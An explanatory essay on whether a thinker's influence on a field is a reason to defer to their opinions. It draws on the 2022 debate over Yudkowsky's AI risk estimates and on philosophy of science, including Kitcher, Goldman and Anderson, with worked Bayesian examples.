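# Influence and reliability: whether a thinker's impact on a field is a reason to defer to their views

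## The question and the dispute that raised it

Some thinkers change a field by stating an idea before most people take it seriously, or by persuading others to spend careers on it. A newcomer to the field meets both the thinker's ideas and their present opinions, and has to decide how much weight the opinions deserve. Having shaped the field looks like a qualification of some kind, and whether it is one is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers were asking how a layperson should choose between experts well before the dispute that gave this question its present form.

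That dispute concerned Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he did more than anyone to develop and spread the idea that advanced AI might kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of that risk no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Several commenters answered by citing Yudkowsky's achievements. Garfinkel replied that a person's effects on the world do not, in themselves, affect how much others should defer to that person.

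He did not object to deference itself. He wrote that if he had ten hours to judge whether some application of nanotechnology was viable, he would not want to ignore the people who had already thought about it, and that learning the chemistry himself would be a poor use of the time. The difficulty is deciding whom to follow and how far.

### Terms

Deference here means moving one's belief or action towards another person's because it is theirs, and not because of the reasons they give. A patient defers if she takes a tablet because her doctor recommends it, but not if she takes it because she has read the trials and found them convincing. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, separates epistemic deferring, where one person thinks another knows better, from deferring to authority, where a person defers because of a formal or social expectation. A junior officer who follows an order she thinks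 mistaken defers to authority. The argument about Yudkowsky concerns only epistemic deferring.

*Epistemic deference*, a short note on a personal website, argues that people can defer only when they don't know all the arguments, because someone who knew the reasoning behind every position in a debate would be an expert of sorts and wouldn't need to rely on anyone. It distinguishes deference from modesty, which means averaging the opinions of the people around you, perhaps weighted by expertise. A deferential person may instead pick a single authority and ignore everyone else. In practice, people combine reading the arguments with deferring, often without noticing. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that readers may go through the arguments on both sides and then adopt Yudkowsky's weighing of them because of his status or confident tone.

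Influence, or impact, is the causal effect a thinker has had on what others believe or do. If a geologist's lectures lead fifty students to study a volcano they would otherwise have ignored, their work on it is part of her influence. Influence is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the thinker. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2022 exchange, asked how many people would be working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) if Yudkowsky had never written about it. He did not think it was obvious that the number would be hugely smaller.

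A track record is the set of dated beliefs and predictions a person has stated, judged by how they turned out and how well justified they were at the time. If the geologist wrote in 2010 that her volcano would erupt before 2015 and it didn't, that prediction belongs to her record even if she has since disowned it. Justification matters because people are sometimes right by luck or wrong despite good reasoning.

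Reliability is how likely a person's beliefs on a given kind of question are to be accurate. A geologist may be reliable about when a volcano will erupt but very unreliable about how an eruption would affect local house prices. Reliability is forward-looking and can't be observed directly, but a track record is one of the main ways others can estimate it.

The last two terms, credence and calibration, concern probabilities. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 70% in rain tomorrow thinks rain is somewhat more than twice as likely as a dry day. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A single forecast provides very little evidence about calibration, which is a problem when the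 forecast people care about is of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### How evidence moves the odds

Learning that a thinker has had great influence will not settle whether that thinker is reliable. At most it shifts the odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The size of the shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the two:

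new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A newcomer who has no idea whether a certain thinker is more reliable on some question than a typical researcher in the field starts at even odds, and then learns that the thinker is influential. If, to use invented numbers, 30% of the more reliable thinkers and 15% of the others become this influential, the likelihood ratio is 30/15, or 2. The odds that the thinker is more reliable become 2 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to about 67%. Equivalently, out of 100 more reliable thinkers and 100 others, 45 become influential, and 30 of those 45 are more reliable.

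The newcomer moves above 50% only because the 30% is higher than the 15%. If thinkers without better judgement win influence just as often, through confidence, good prose or luck, the ratio is 1 and the newcomer stays at 50%. Someone who began with lower odds of 1 to 4 (20%) would reach only 2 to 4 (33%) on the same evidence. Other evidence can also lower the odds. If, among influential thinkers, a poor track record is half as common in the reliable ones as in the rest, then learning of one halves the newcomer's odds, from 2 to 1 back to even.

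### The exchange of June 2022

The dispute was prompted by an essay known as "Death with Dignity", which Yudkowsky had published that April on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Garfinkel described Yudkowsky as now believing that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals at odds with human interests, had a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky's exact estimate was a matter of guesswork. One commenter put it at around 95% and said the 99.99% others had heard applied only "without miracles", meaning if none of his claims was too pessimistic.

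Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he said was still extremely high. He feared that an inflated estimate would lead people to neglect other risks, make them anxious, and give their community a reputation for irrationality. He worried most about newcomers, who were inclined to defer to well-known figures and might not know how widely opinions varied. He cited the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity" as a sign of deference, because he thought the essay contained no significant new arguments. A commenter who worked at MIRI disputed this inference, since Yudkowsky had written hundreds of thousands of words before the essay on why he thought alignment was hard. Both could be right, since different readers presumably reacted for different reasons.

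Garfinkel made his case in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by using evidence and calculation. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else and had developed many of the first arguments for it. He weighed this against a list of Yudkowsky's predictions about technology, going back to the late 1990s, that he considered dramatic and overconfident. He told readers that he had cherry-picked the predictions. He later said that the two considerations at least cancelled out, and admitted that the post had done little to defend that weighing.

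He suggested giving a lot of weight to the average view among smart people who had spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject, which he considered a better rule but still a flawed one. The flaw he saw was that people who already fear AI are more likely to work on AI risk, so the group's average estimate of the risk may be too high.

Garfinkel also noted that Yudkowsky was not asking anyone to defer to him. Yudkowsky had explained his reasoning at great length so that people could judge it on its merits, and had often warned against too much deference. One commenter added that, on Yudkowsky's own account, humanity needs many people who reach new insights about alignment unprompted, and that if everyone waits for his insights, he becomes the bottleneck and everyone dies. The argument was therefore about how readers should behave, and Yudkowsky's own wishes do not settle that.

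Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the most forceful reply in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought Yudkowsky plainly deserved more deference than other smart people who had studied the matter, because he had proved to be one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very hard topic. Ngo argued that most people without embarrassing predictions had never made any big claims, and that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He also noted that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he found more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel had mentioned that researchers now gave less weight to one of Yudkowsky's catastrophe scenarios. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that without Yudkowsky there would have been no such researchers to survey, and that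 this should count in his favour at least as much as their change of view counted against him.

Garfinkel told Ngo that he was confusing the question of whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker with the question of whether his credences deserve unusual weight. Garfinkel was happy to grant that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative. But by 2022 the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

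Garfinkel answered Branwen with an example about calibration. In it, someone in 2020 puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. Russia then invades Ukraine, and most people raise their own estimates, though they stay closer to 0% than to 50%. The shift in opinion vindicates the early warner in one sense, but they were not necessarily better calibrated than the people who changed their estimates, and they may never have had good enough evidence for a figure as high as 50%. Garfinkel allowed that such a person might still have insights that others have neglected and should take seriously.

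Garfinkel made the general claim in those same reflections. He granted that Yudkowsky's effect on the world had been large and, at least in expectation, probably very positive, because his work had massively increased the number of people who took an important risk seriously. But he thought this impact gave little additional reason to defer to Yudkowsky, and supported this with a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky's ideas spread through a freak magnetic storm instead of publication. He was not sure that anyone disagreed, though at least one commenter did.

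### Two questions and three positions

People in the exchange often argued about two questions at once: whether influence is a reason to defer, and how to judge a record of beliefs without letting their influence bias the verdict. Someone who thinks influence is no reason to defer still has to assess the record, and Garfinkel's post shows how easily that goes wrong. He used the examples that came to mind and later regretted not saying so, since readers can't tell how representative the examples are without knowing how he chose them. One critic was confident they could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism.

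Three positions on influence emerged. Garfinkel held that deference should depend on what a person believed and how accurate or well justified those beliefs were, and that influence is no reason in itself to defer. The commenter who disagreed with him treated influence as evidence of good judgement, because someone who keeps doing important things probably has true beliefs about what is important. The commenter also thought that the agreement of many smart people carries some information. Ngo argued that original thinkers should guide attention and action, so that people look to them for which ideas to take seriously but are much warier of copying their probabilities. A month later, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) expanded this into a proposal that people defer to the advice a worldview gives without adopting its credences.

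## The view that influence is no reason in itself

Garfinkel defended this view with what he called a dumb thought experiment, in reflections he posted after the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He asked readers to suppose that Yudkowsky wrote all the same things but never published them, and that a freak magnetic storm then implanted the same ideas in the brains of the people who would have read him. These people would have the thoughts they have now, but Yudkowsky would have had no effect on them. Garfinkel didn't think this lack of influence would count against deferring to Yudkowsky. He thought all that ultimately mattered was the record of what Yudkowsky had believed and the evidence about how accurate or justified those beliefs were.

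The storm in Garfinkel's story leaves readers as they are and removes only Yudkowsky's part in making them that way. If the manuscripts had stayed in a drawer instead, he would have had no effect, but fewer people would also have thought about AI risk, so a reader might trust him less just because the whole subject seemed stranger. Garfinkel doesn't say so, but someone in the story has to find the manuscripts, because nobody can defer to a man whose opinions they don't know. The story also sets aside the criticism that publication brings, which can improve an author's beliefs. Yudkowsky writes the same things with or without the storm, so his beliefs are the same in both cases, however he formed them.

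Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. How far people should defer to someone on a question depends on how accurate that person's beliefs about it are likely to be.
2. The evidence on this is what the person has believed, how those beliefs turned out and how well justified they were at the time.
3. A person's effect on the world could vanish while all of that evidence stayed the same, as it does in the storm.
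4. So a person's effect on the world is not in itself a reason to defer to them.

Influence could still be a clue to good judgement, even if it is no reason to defer in itself. A full car park is a clue that a restaurant is good, though the cars don't improve the food, and a diner who has eaten there twenty times can ignore them. The thought experiment can't rule out that influence is a clue of this kind, because it gives the reader Yudkowsky's complete writings, and a reader who has those doesn't need the clue. Garfinkel said only that Yudkowsky's effect on the world did not give people "much additional reason" to defer, which allows for a little.

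His account of the evidence is easier to dispute. A commenter replied that the visible quality of a person's reasoning and how well their views fit what is already known each matter at least as much as their track record. On subjects such as advanced AI or moral philosophy, the commenter argued, nobody can test the main claims with simple experiments, so a reader who ignored the arguments would discard most of the evidence. That seems right, and Garfinkel had partly allowed for it by asking how justified the beliefs were as well as whether they came true. But it doesn't make influence a reason to defer, because the unpublished manuscripts contain the reasoning as well as the predictions, and a reader could assess both.

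Garfinkel still thought it made sense to applaud Yudkowsky for his influence, including the essays that had helped huge numbers of people think more clearly. People can be grateful for a thinker's influence without relying on his predictions.

### Influence without accuracy, and accuracy without influence

The storm removes the influence but leaves the beliefs, and the argument also works in reverse. Suppose a volcano observatory's press officer privately thinks the geologists are alarmists, but his leaflets persuade ten thousand people to leave before an eruption. He has spread a true belief without holding it. When the volcano shows signs of erupting again the following year, the residents may be grateful to him, but they have no reason to ask his opinion on whether to leave. A colleague who wrote the same leaflets and believed them would have had the same influence, but her opinion would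 at least have been right the last time.

People also spread false beliefs that they do hold, or say they hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) mentions Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claims to have shown a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Few medical claims of that decade had a larger effect on what parents believed, and nobody thinks that influence is a reason to trust Wakefield about vaccines.

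The opposite case is an author who is right but has no influence. In a 2012 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan discussed an example, his fellow economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had argued for "dealism", roughly the view that economists should help people find deals they can all accept. Caplan pointed out that Hanson had spent decades proposing unconventional deals and that policymakers had consistently ignored him, so by Hanson's own standard he was an abysmal failure.

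Caplan rejected the standard. He judged scholars by the important truths they discovered, and by that measure he thought Hanson a great success, citing his work on betting markets and health economics. If the test were getting policies adopted, Caplan said, he and almost every scholar he admired would fail it. The exception he named was Jonathan Gruber, a leading architect of the American health reforms known as Romneycare and Obamacare. Caplan thought this was enough to show that the test was absurd. He thought it far better to discover truths that never leave the university than to spread "errors that take the world by storm".

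The Gruber example will persuade only readers who share Caplan's low opinion of those reforms. One of Caplan's readers asked whether his real complaint was that the economists who get things done tend to be ones he disagrees with. The same reader argued that a truth that can't leave the university is by definition unimportant, and noted that engineers and biologists see their discoveries put to real use. The last point has some force, because a bridge that stands up is evidence that the engineer's calculations were right, but a law that passes is mainly evidence that enough legislators voted for it. An effect is evidence that a belief is accurate only if it would not have happened had the belief been false.

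Caplan was also answering a slightly different question from Garfinkel's. He wanted to know whom to admire, and he counted even Hanson's errors in his favour because they were fruitful. Someone deciding whether to adopt Hanson's probability for some event needs to know how often he errs, including when his errors are fruitful. Caplan's remark supports separating truth from influence, but a scholar could meet his standard with a few great discoveries and many mistaken beliefs.

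Another reader, Gabriel Rossman, described a case in which an author offered influence as a substitute for accuracy. In 1996 a sociology journal published a critique showing that Lenore Weitzman's book *The Divorce Revolution* had massively overstated its headline statistic. Rossman recalled that Weitzman replied, in part, that the statistic's effect on policy mattered more than its accuracy. If the policies were good, that might justify publishing the book, but it isn't a reason to believe the statistic or the next one from the same source.

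### If others would have spread the idea anyway

A thinker's influence depends on what would have happened without them, so other people can make it larger or smaller. Suppose a thousand researchers take up a problem after reading one woman's book. Historians then find that a rival had a similar book ready for the printer, which would have drawn in nine hundred of them a year later. Her influence shrinks from a thousand researchers to a hundred, apart from bringing the other nine hundred in a year earlier. The discovery doesn't change what she wrote or how many of her predictions came true. If deference followed influence, readers who learned about the rival would have to trust her much less. That would be strange, since learning that someone else reached the same view independently is, if anything, mildly reassuring.

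If a thinker and a rival had the same idea within a year of each other, it was probably not all that hard to have, so having had it is weaker evidence of unusual insight. This is a judgement about the question's difficulty, and it would hold even if neither book had sold a copy.

Garfinkel suspected that people overstated Yudkowsky's influence in this way. He had seen people suggest that, without Yudkowsky's writing, the effective altruism community might know little about Bayesian reasoning or the importance of overcoming bias, and he didn't find that plausible. Before he had any contact with the community, he had learned about Bayes' theorem, research on biases in human judgement, population ethics and arguments for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics from college classes and books such as *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He admitted that he had been lucky in his classes, and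 that learning about these topics would have been harder with a different major or a few years earlier.

One person's education is weak evidence about a whole community, and it concerns general ideas about reasoning much more than AI risk, where Yudkowsky played a larger part. Garfinkel introduced the story by repeating that he wasn't sure the question was relevant, and his own argument implies that it isn't. He could have conceded that nobody in the community would have heard of Bayes without Yudkowsky and still kept the same view about deference.

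### How scientists decide whom to trust

The separation of authority from influence has a precedent in the philosophy of science. In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Philip Kitcher examined how scientists assign authority to one another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains that Kitcher considers what he calls calibration a crucial part of this process. Kitcher uses the word to mean something like checking an instrument against a known standard, not comparing probabilities with how often events occur.

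In direct calibration, a scientist uses her own opinions on a subject to assess a colleague. If a chemist has studied ten compounds and a colleague's claims agree with her results on nine of them, she has some reason to believe him about an eleventh that she has never handled. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of people she has already checked herself. If she can't assess a third researcher, she can ask the same colleague about him. At each step someone compares one set of beliefs with another, and it makes no difference how many students the third researcher has trained or how many laboratories have copied his methods.

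However, influence can still affect this process indirectly. If the chemist learned the subject from her colleague's textbook, some of the nine agreements are only his own opinions repeated. This is a serious problem in a small field founded by one or two people, because almost everyone qualified to check the founders has learned from them.

A newcomer can't start the process, because it begins from one's own opinions about the subject. Goldman was mainly interested in people in that position. He defined a reputational expert as someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not they are. By his definition, a real expert has more true beliefs about the field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. A real expert must also know a substantial body of truths, so merely avoiding a few common mistakes isn't enough, and must be able to reach true answers to new questions. A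 thinker could meet all of these conditions without having convinced anyone. Influence is a good way to acquire the reputation, which is presumably why newcomers so easily confuse influence with expertise.

Allchin (1999), in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?*, similarly distinguished a scientist's record from the signs that people use in its place. He argued that trusting a scientist is basically simple induction, since we infer that she will probably be reliable because she has been reliable before. Scientists who work closely together may know each other's records well enough to reason this way. Others rely on indirect signs, such as the laboratory where she trained or the university that hired her, and may also respond to a confident voice or an attractive personality. The gentlemen of seventeenth-century English science relied on signs such as manners and Christian faith.

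Allchin regarded such signs as useful short cuts that can fail, and thought that only experience could show which of them track reliability. He also warned that people can exploit a sign to win acceptance for claims they haven't substantiated. In *Trust in Science*, Rolin argues that when titles and official positions stop matching who deserves trust, some people get more credence than they merit and others get less. These points are compatible with Garfinkel's argument. If influence belongs on Allchin's list of signs, its value depends on how well it tracks the record, and someone who can examine the record directly needs it less.

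Kitcher also built models of scientists who care more about credit than about truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated credit and truth as separate goods and looked for ways to arrange a community's rewards so that scientists who seek credit also produce truth. Such an arrangement would be unnecessary if credit automatically went to true beliefs.

### Whether pioneers deserve extra weight

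Being early is different from being influential, since a person can be the first to take an idea seriously and persuade nobody. When someone adopted a belief is part of their track record, and the storm doesn't change it. Garfinkel therefore treated pioneers as a separate question. He claimed that being one of the first to identify an idea, develop it or take it seriously doesn't necessarily make a person's predictions about it unusually reliable.

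Garfinkel gave two analogies. The first was the theory that covid-19 came from a laboratory leak. People at first dismissed it, but he didn't think we can assume that the first person to take it seriously is now the most reliable judge of whether it is true. The second was the many-worlds interpretation, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. He thought the physicist who originated it, if still alive, might not be the best person to predict whether it is right.

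The first person to suspect a laboratory leak had very little evidence. Later investigators could read everything that had come out since, and being first gives nobody better access to that material. In Goldman's terms, one true and unpopular belief falls well short of a substantial body of truths. The comparison rather favors Garfinkel's case, though, because the first person to suspect a leak may have thought about it only briefly, while Yudkowsky had been thinking about AI for some two decades. Many-worlds is the closer parallel, since its originator worked the theory out in detail, and most people would probably want to hear his opinion before a randomly chosen physicist's. Garfinkel could agree with them, since he denied only that we can assume the originator would be the best judge of all.

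He accepted that there are reasons to give pioneers special weight, the basic one being that they have had more time to think about the subject than anyone else. This advantage shrinks as a field ages. A pioneer with twelve years' experience has thought about the problem for six times as long as a colleague with two. Twenty years later, they have thirty-two and twenty-two years' experience, and the ratio is below one and a half.

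Against this, Garfinkel worried that pioneers grow attached to their theories and so lean towards believing that the theories are true and as important as possible. This seems especially likely when a career or an organisation depends on the theory, though the same is true of many people who join a field later.

He also worried that some people are early simply because they are too confident. Suppose a hundred researchers look at the same thin evidence for some danger, and the evidence justifies a probability of about 5%. Most of them estimate between 1% and 10%, but one arrives at 40% and writes the first book on the subject, while the others work on other things. Anyone who later looks up the pioneer will find the highest of the hundred estimates. If better evidence then raises everyone's estimates, the pioneer will seem to have foreseen the danger, like the early warner in Garfinkel's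 nuclear war example.

Some people adopt a belief early because they noticed evidence that everyone else had overlooked. A reader can't distinguish them from other early adopters by the date of the belief, but might be able to by looking at the reasons they gave at the time or at the other ideas they adopted early, including any that failed.

Garfinkel's remaining reason for caution was that we have less evidence that pioneers are open-minded than that converts are. He cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was publicly fairly dismissive of AI risk before he took it seriously. Karnofsky then wrote a document about why he had been dismissive and what he could learn from that. Garfinkel thought this could be evidence in favour of Karnofsky's future judgement, since someone who moves towards a view they once dismissed has shown at least a bit of humility.

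This is probably the weakest of his reasons. The convert had to get the question wrong before he could correct himself, and a pioneer who was right from the start had no such opportunity. Pioneers can also show open-mindedness in other ways. Yudkowsky had written about why it took him so long to worry about misaligned AI, although Garfinkel didn't think this addressed the overconfident predictions he had listed.

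Garfinkel concluded that, all else being equal, people should tend to defer more to pioneers, but that other evidence can override this. He could therefore credit Yudkowsky for his head start and still advise readers to trust his estimates no more than those of other established researchers. Pioneers deserve the extra deference because they have worked on the problem for longer, not because they were influential, so an unknown person whose dated notes showed they had worked on it for just as long would deserve it too.

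## The view that influence is evidence of good judgement

The commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* who disagreed with Garfinkel about influence briefly gave two reasons. Others in the discussion made related arguments, and philosophers and researchers who study how people learn from one another have developed the same idea at greater length. All these arguments treat influence as evidence of good judgement, so none of them has to claim that influence gained by luck would deserve deference.

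### Choosing what to work on

The commenter first argued that a history of doing things with large good effects is evidence that a thinker's beliefs about what is important are true. People usually compare thinkers by their predictions, but thinkers also have to decide which problems deserve years of work, and those decisions depend on what they believe is important. If Yudkowsky had never published his work, readers wouldn't know that he had thought it worth publishing, so he couldn't get credit for being right about that.

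Actions can reveal such beliefs better than statements do. If a geologist tells interviewers that a certain volcano is the most urgent problem in her field but spends her career on sandstone, her colleagues will doubt that she means it. The commenter who worked at MIRI made a similar point about Yudkowsky's early fear of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. Garfinkel had counted this fear against Yudkowsky, partly because Yudkowsky had devoted years of his life to it. The commenter thought better of Yudkowsky than of a hypothetical high-school student who held some other unusual view just as confidently but did nothing about it.

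Successful choices are stronger evidence of good judgement when there are more of them and fewer failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with good judgement pick an important project 60% of the time and everyone else does so 30% of the time. One success then doubles the odds that a person has good judgement, and three successes multiply them by eight. Each failure multiplies the odds by 40/70, or about 0.57, so three successes and two failures together multiply them by about 2.6. This calculation assumes that the successes are independent, but an institute, a set of essays and a community that all serve one cause are closer to one good choice than to three.

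The founding of MIRI, surely one of Yudkowsky's most consequential decisions, is an awkward case for this argument. As Garfinkel understood it, a substantial part of the justification was the belief that nanotechnology would arrive soon and cause human extinction by default. The institute originally planned to build a superintelligent AI in time to prevent this. Yudkowsky had guessed that such nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, but it did not, and he later wrote that his plans for building AI had overlooked how hard and how important it was to align it. If Garfinkel is right about the history, Yudkowsky made a highly consequential decision for mostly mistaken reasons. His defenders could fairly say he was right that a few people ought to worry about very powerful technology before it exists, but that is a much vaguer belief than the one that helped justify founding MIRI.

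Calling the effects good is also somewhat circular. A doctor who persuades a town to boil its water can point to the fall in cholera. Yudkowsky persuaded people to work on preventing a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and whether this was a good use of their time depends on how likely the catastrophe was. Garfinkel was willing to call the effect positive, at least in expectation, because he thought a risk of a few per cent was well worth working on. By that reasoning, the effect would be positive whether the true risk was 5% or 95%, so a positive effect can't help a reader choose between the two figures.

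Much of the argument from choice is compatible with what Garfinkel said. He wanted people to judge Yudkowsky by his beliefs, and Yudkowsky's decision to publish expressed a belief about what was important. A dated note in a drawer reading "these are the most important essays I could write" would have expressed the same belief, although less convincingly than years of work. The commenter adds that a list of explicit predictions is too narrow a record because it leaves out what a person chose to do.

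### The agreement of capable readers

The commenter's second argument was that many smart people had thought about Yudkowsky's opinions and agreed with him. The commenter said their agreement was information, though imperfect, that Garfinkel's magnetic storm example left out.

Garfinkel's wording allows two readings of the storm. If the storm makes people believe Yudkowsky's conclusions directly, their agreement is no evidence for those conclusions. If it only puts the essays into their heads, as though they had read them, they can still judge the reasoning, and their agreement is as much evidence as it would be after ordinary publication. The argument is strongest when people examined the ideas themselves, as the commenter described them doing.

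Some people who agreed with Yudkowsky, at least in part, had clearly assessed his ideas for themselves. Ngo drew attention to a new post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's best-known critics, listing where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. Ngo expected many other researchers to accept the points on the list of agreements, and called that list a significant testament to Yudkowsky's track record. Another commenter had been interested in probability, human biases and utilitarianism before finding Yudkowsky's forum, so Yudkowsky's essays seemed to express familiar ideas well. AI risk was one of the ideas that seemed more original, and the commenter took a long time to conclude that it was both true and extremely important.

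Slow agreement from someone who started out unconvinced is better evidence of Yudkowsky's good judgement than quick agreement from an admirer. An onlooker still has to check how much of the agreement comes from the arguments and how much from deference to him, since agreement out of deference adds little evidence beyond his own opinion.

Agreement also supports only the claims that people agreed with. In an argument about Yudkowsky's essays on quantum mechanics, which defended the many-worlds interpretation, one commenter, a former professional physicist, said he respected Yudkowsky more because they kept reaching the same conclusions, even in areas where the commenter thought the physics literature was a mess. Another commenter cited Scott Aaronson, an authority on quantum computing, who had enjoyed the essays and thought they got the technical material mostly right, but suspected that a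 gap in Yudkowsky's knowledge had made him too sure of his conclusion. A reader who learned only that experts liked the essays might take this as support for Yudkowsky's confidence, which Aaronson did not share.

Christiano's list similarly shows that a capable critic accepted much of what Yudkowsky said about how AI might go wrong. But Christiano also listed his disagreements, so nobody could reasonably cite him as a supporter of the whole view, least of all the claim that doom is nearly certain.

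### Whether the field's retreat can count against him

Gwern Branwen also argued from the uptake of Yudkowsky's ideas, but his concern was weighing the evidence fairly. Garfinkel had noted that most researchers had become less convinced of a scenario central to Yudkowsky's early arguments, in which an AI improves itself very suddenly and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Branwen argued that if this partial retreat counts against Yudkowsky, the existence of the field in which it happened must count in his favour.

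Invented figures can illustrate the objection. Suppose that before anyone wrote about the scenario, a hundred computer scientists would have given it an average probability of 1%. They read the early essays, raise their average to 50% and change careers. Ten years later, after much debate, their average is 30%. A critic who measures from when they entered the field will find that the average has moved twenty points away from the founder's view, but it is still twenty-nine points closer to that view than it was before they read the essays.

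Branwen is right that a critic can't choose the starting date to suit the conclusion. But each point of the later fall may deserve more weight than each point of the original rise. The people who changed careers were the ones the essays persuaded. Others presumably read the same essays and stayed where they were, and nobody surveyed them. The fall took place among people who had already accepted the idea and had professional reasons to keep believing it, and it came after they had learned more.

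The two movements also concern somewhat different claims. By working in the field, researchers show that they think advanced AI could be very dangerous. They retreated from one account of how the danger would arrive. Someone could stop believing in sudden self-improvement and keep a job in AI safety, just as an epidemiologist who stops expecting the next pandemic to be influenza still has work to do. The field's existence is therefore some evidence that Yudkowsky was right to raise the alarm, though the retreat is some evidence that he was too confident about the details.

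Even the second point can be disputed. The commenter from MIRI thought that the original simple arguments justified a very high probability of the sudden scenario, and that people who had moved towards it only after a recent debate should have been about as confident years earlier. Garfinkel later clarified that he meant the early arguments had gaps, and that counterarguments published later, which changed several people's minds, showed that very high confidence had been unreasonable at the time. He wasn't claiming a consensus against the sudden scenario, so his criticism doesn't depend on how many researchers there are or who recruited them.

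### The comparison with Leo Szilard

Another commenter compared Yudkowsky with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. The commenter wrote that Szilard was wrong about some things, including a prediction that the Nazis would win the coming war, but that he was right, several years before everyone else, that there would be a bomb and that it would endanger all of humanity. On this basis, the commenter ranked Yudkowsky among the ten best people in the world to defer to about AI risk, and arguably first.

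The commenter thought nobody else who had been discussing the subject for more than twenty years had a record as good as Yudkowsky's. Over the last ten years, though, the commenter thought Nick Bostrom, the researcher Carl Shulman and perhaps a few others had records as good as his, and over the last five, about a dozen people had somewhat better ones. So even on this favourable account, a reader who cared about recent judgement could have consulted plenty of others.

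The same commenter thought Yudkowsky was arrogant, overconfident and biased towards pessimism, and advised people who deferred to him to move towards his credences without adopting them. Those people might conclude that humanity was probably doomed, but they shouldn't put the chance at 99%. This advice is closer to Garfinkel's position than the ranking suggests, although Garfinkel would have said that even "probably" was much too high.

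Someone else in the discussion similarly said that Yudkowsky was a bit like the first person to warn about nuclear war, five years before countries began building the bombs. They said he had led the movement to take AI risk seriously when almost nobody was talking about it, and that top academics had since become interested. Garfinkel agreed that this was an important part of the record and said he perhaps should have emphasised it more.

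But academic interest shows that a warning persuaded people, whereas a country building a bomb shows that the physics was right, whatever anyone thinks of the person who predicted it. Progress in AI since 2022 has made it much harder to dismiss the idea of very capable systems, which vindicates part of what Yudkowsky expected. His central prediction, that such systems will kill everyone, remains untested.

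Szilard's own history also fits poorly with the view that influence is evidence of good judgement. In early 1939, by Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi thought there was only a remote possibility that a chain reaction in uranium would work. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. Fermi had just received a Nobel Prize and was far more eminent than Szilard, so a newcomer who followed the more influential physicist would have followed the one who took the bomb less seriously. Szilard's great influence came afterwards, mainly through the letter to President Roosevelt that he helped to write and Einstein signed. Listening to him in early 1939 would have been justified because he had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years.

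### Leaders of a field in Anderson's ranking

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has given a more systematic reason to listen to influential people. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she asked how citizens without scientific training could decide which scientists to believe, with global warming as her main example. They can't assess the climate models themselves. Anderson argued that they can assess the people, with information that anyone can find on the internet. She ranked levels of expertise from lowest to highest, roughly as follows:

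1. people with no scientific training;
2. people with a science degree, or a professional qualification in a remote specialty;
3. scientists with doctorates in other fields;
4. outside scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician who checks the field's statistics;
5. scientists with doctorates in the field;
6. scientists who regularly publish research in the field;
7. scientists whose current findings other experts recognise and use in their own research;
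8. leaders, who have advanced theories that won general acceptance, opened major new lines of research or developed methods that became standard.

The first five levels depend on training, and the sixth on continuing to do research. A scientist's standing at the top two levels depends on influence. Anderson suggested that laypeople could recognise people at the seventh level by signs such as citations and major grants, and the leaders above them also by prizes and election to scientific academies.

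Influence on other experts is a plausible sign of expertise because experts risk something when they rely on a colleague's work. If a chemist builds two years of experiments on someone else's method and the method is faulty, her experiments are likely to fail and she has good reason to find out why. A method that hundreds of laboratories have used for a decade has been tested many times, even if nobody set out to test it. Readers of a bestselling book face no such risk. Wakefield's influence on parents would not have moved him up Anderson's ranking, because other researchers could not build on his claim about vaccines.

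Anderson didn't want laypeople to rely on rank alone. She also told them to check for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or earlier misrepresentation, and for irresponsible habits, such as repeating a claim without answering those who have refuted it. A leading scientist could fail these checks. Laypeople should then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree with one another.

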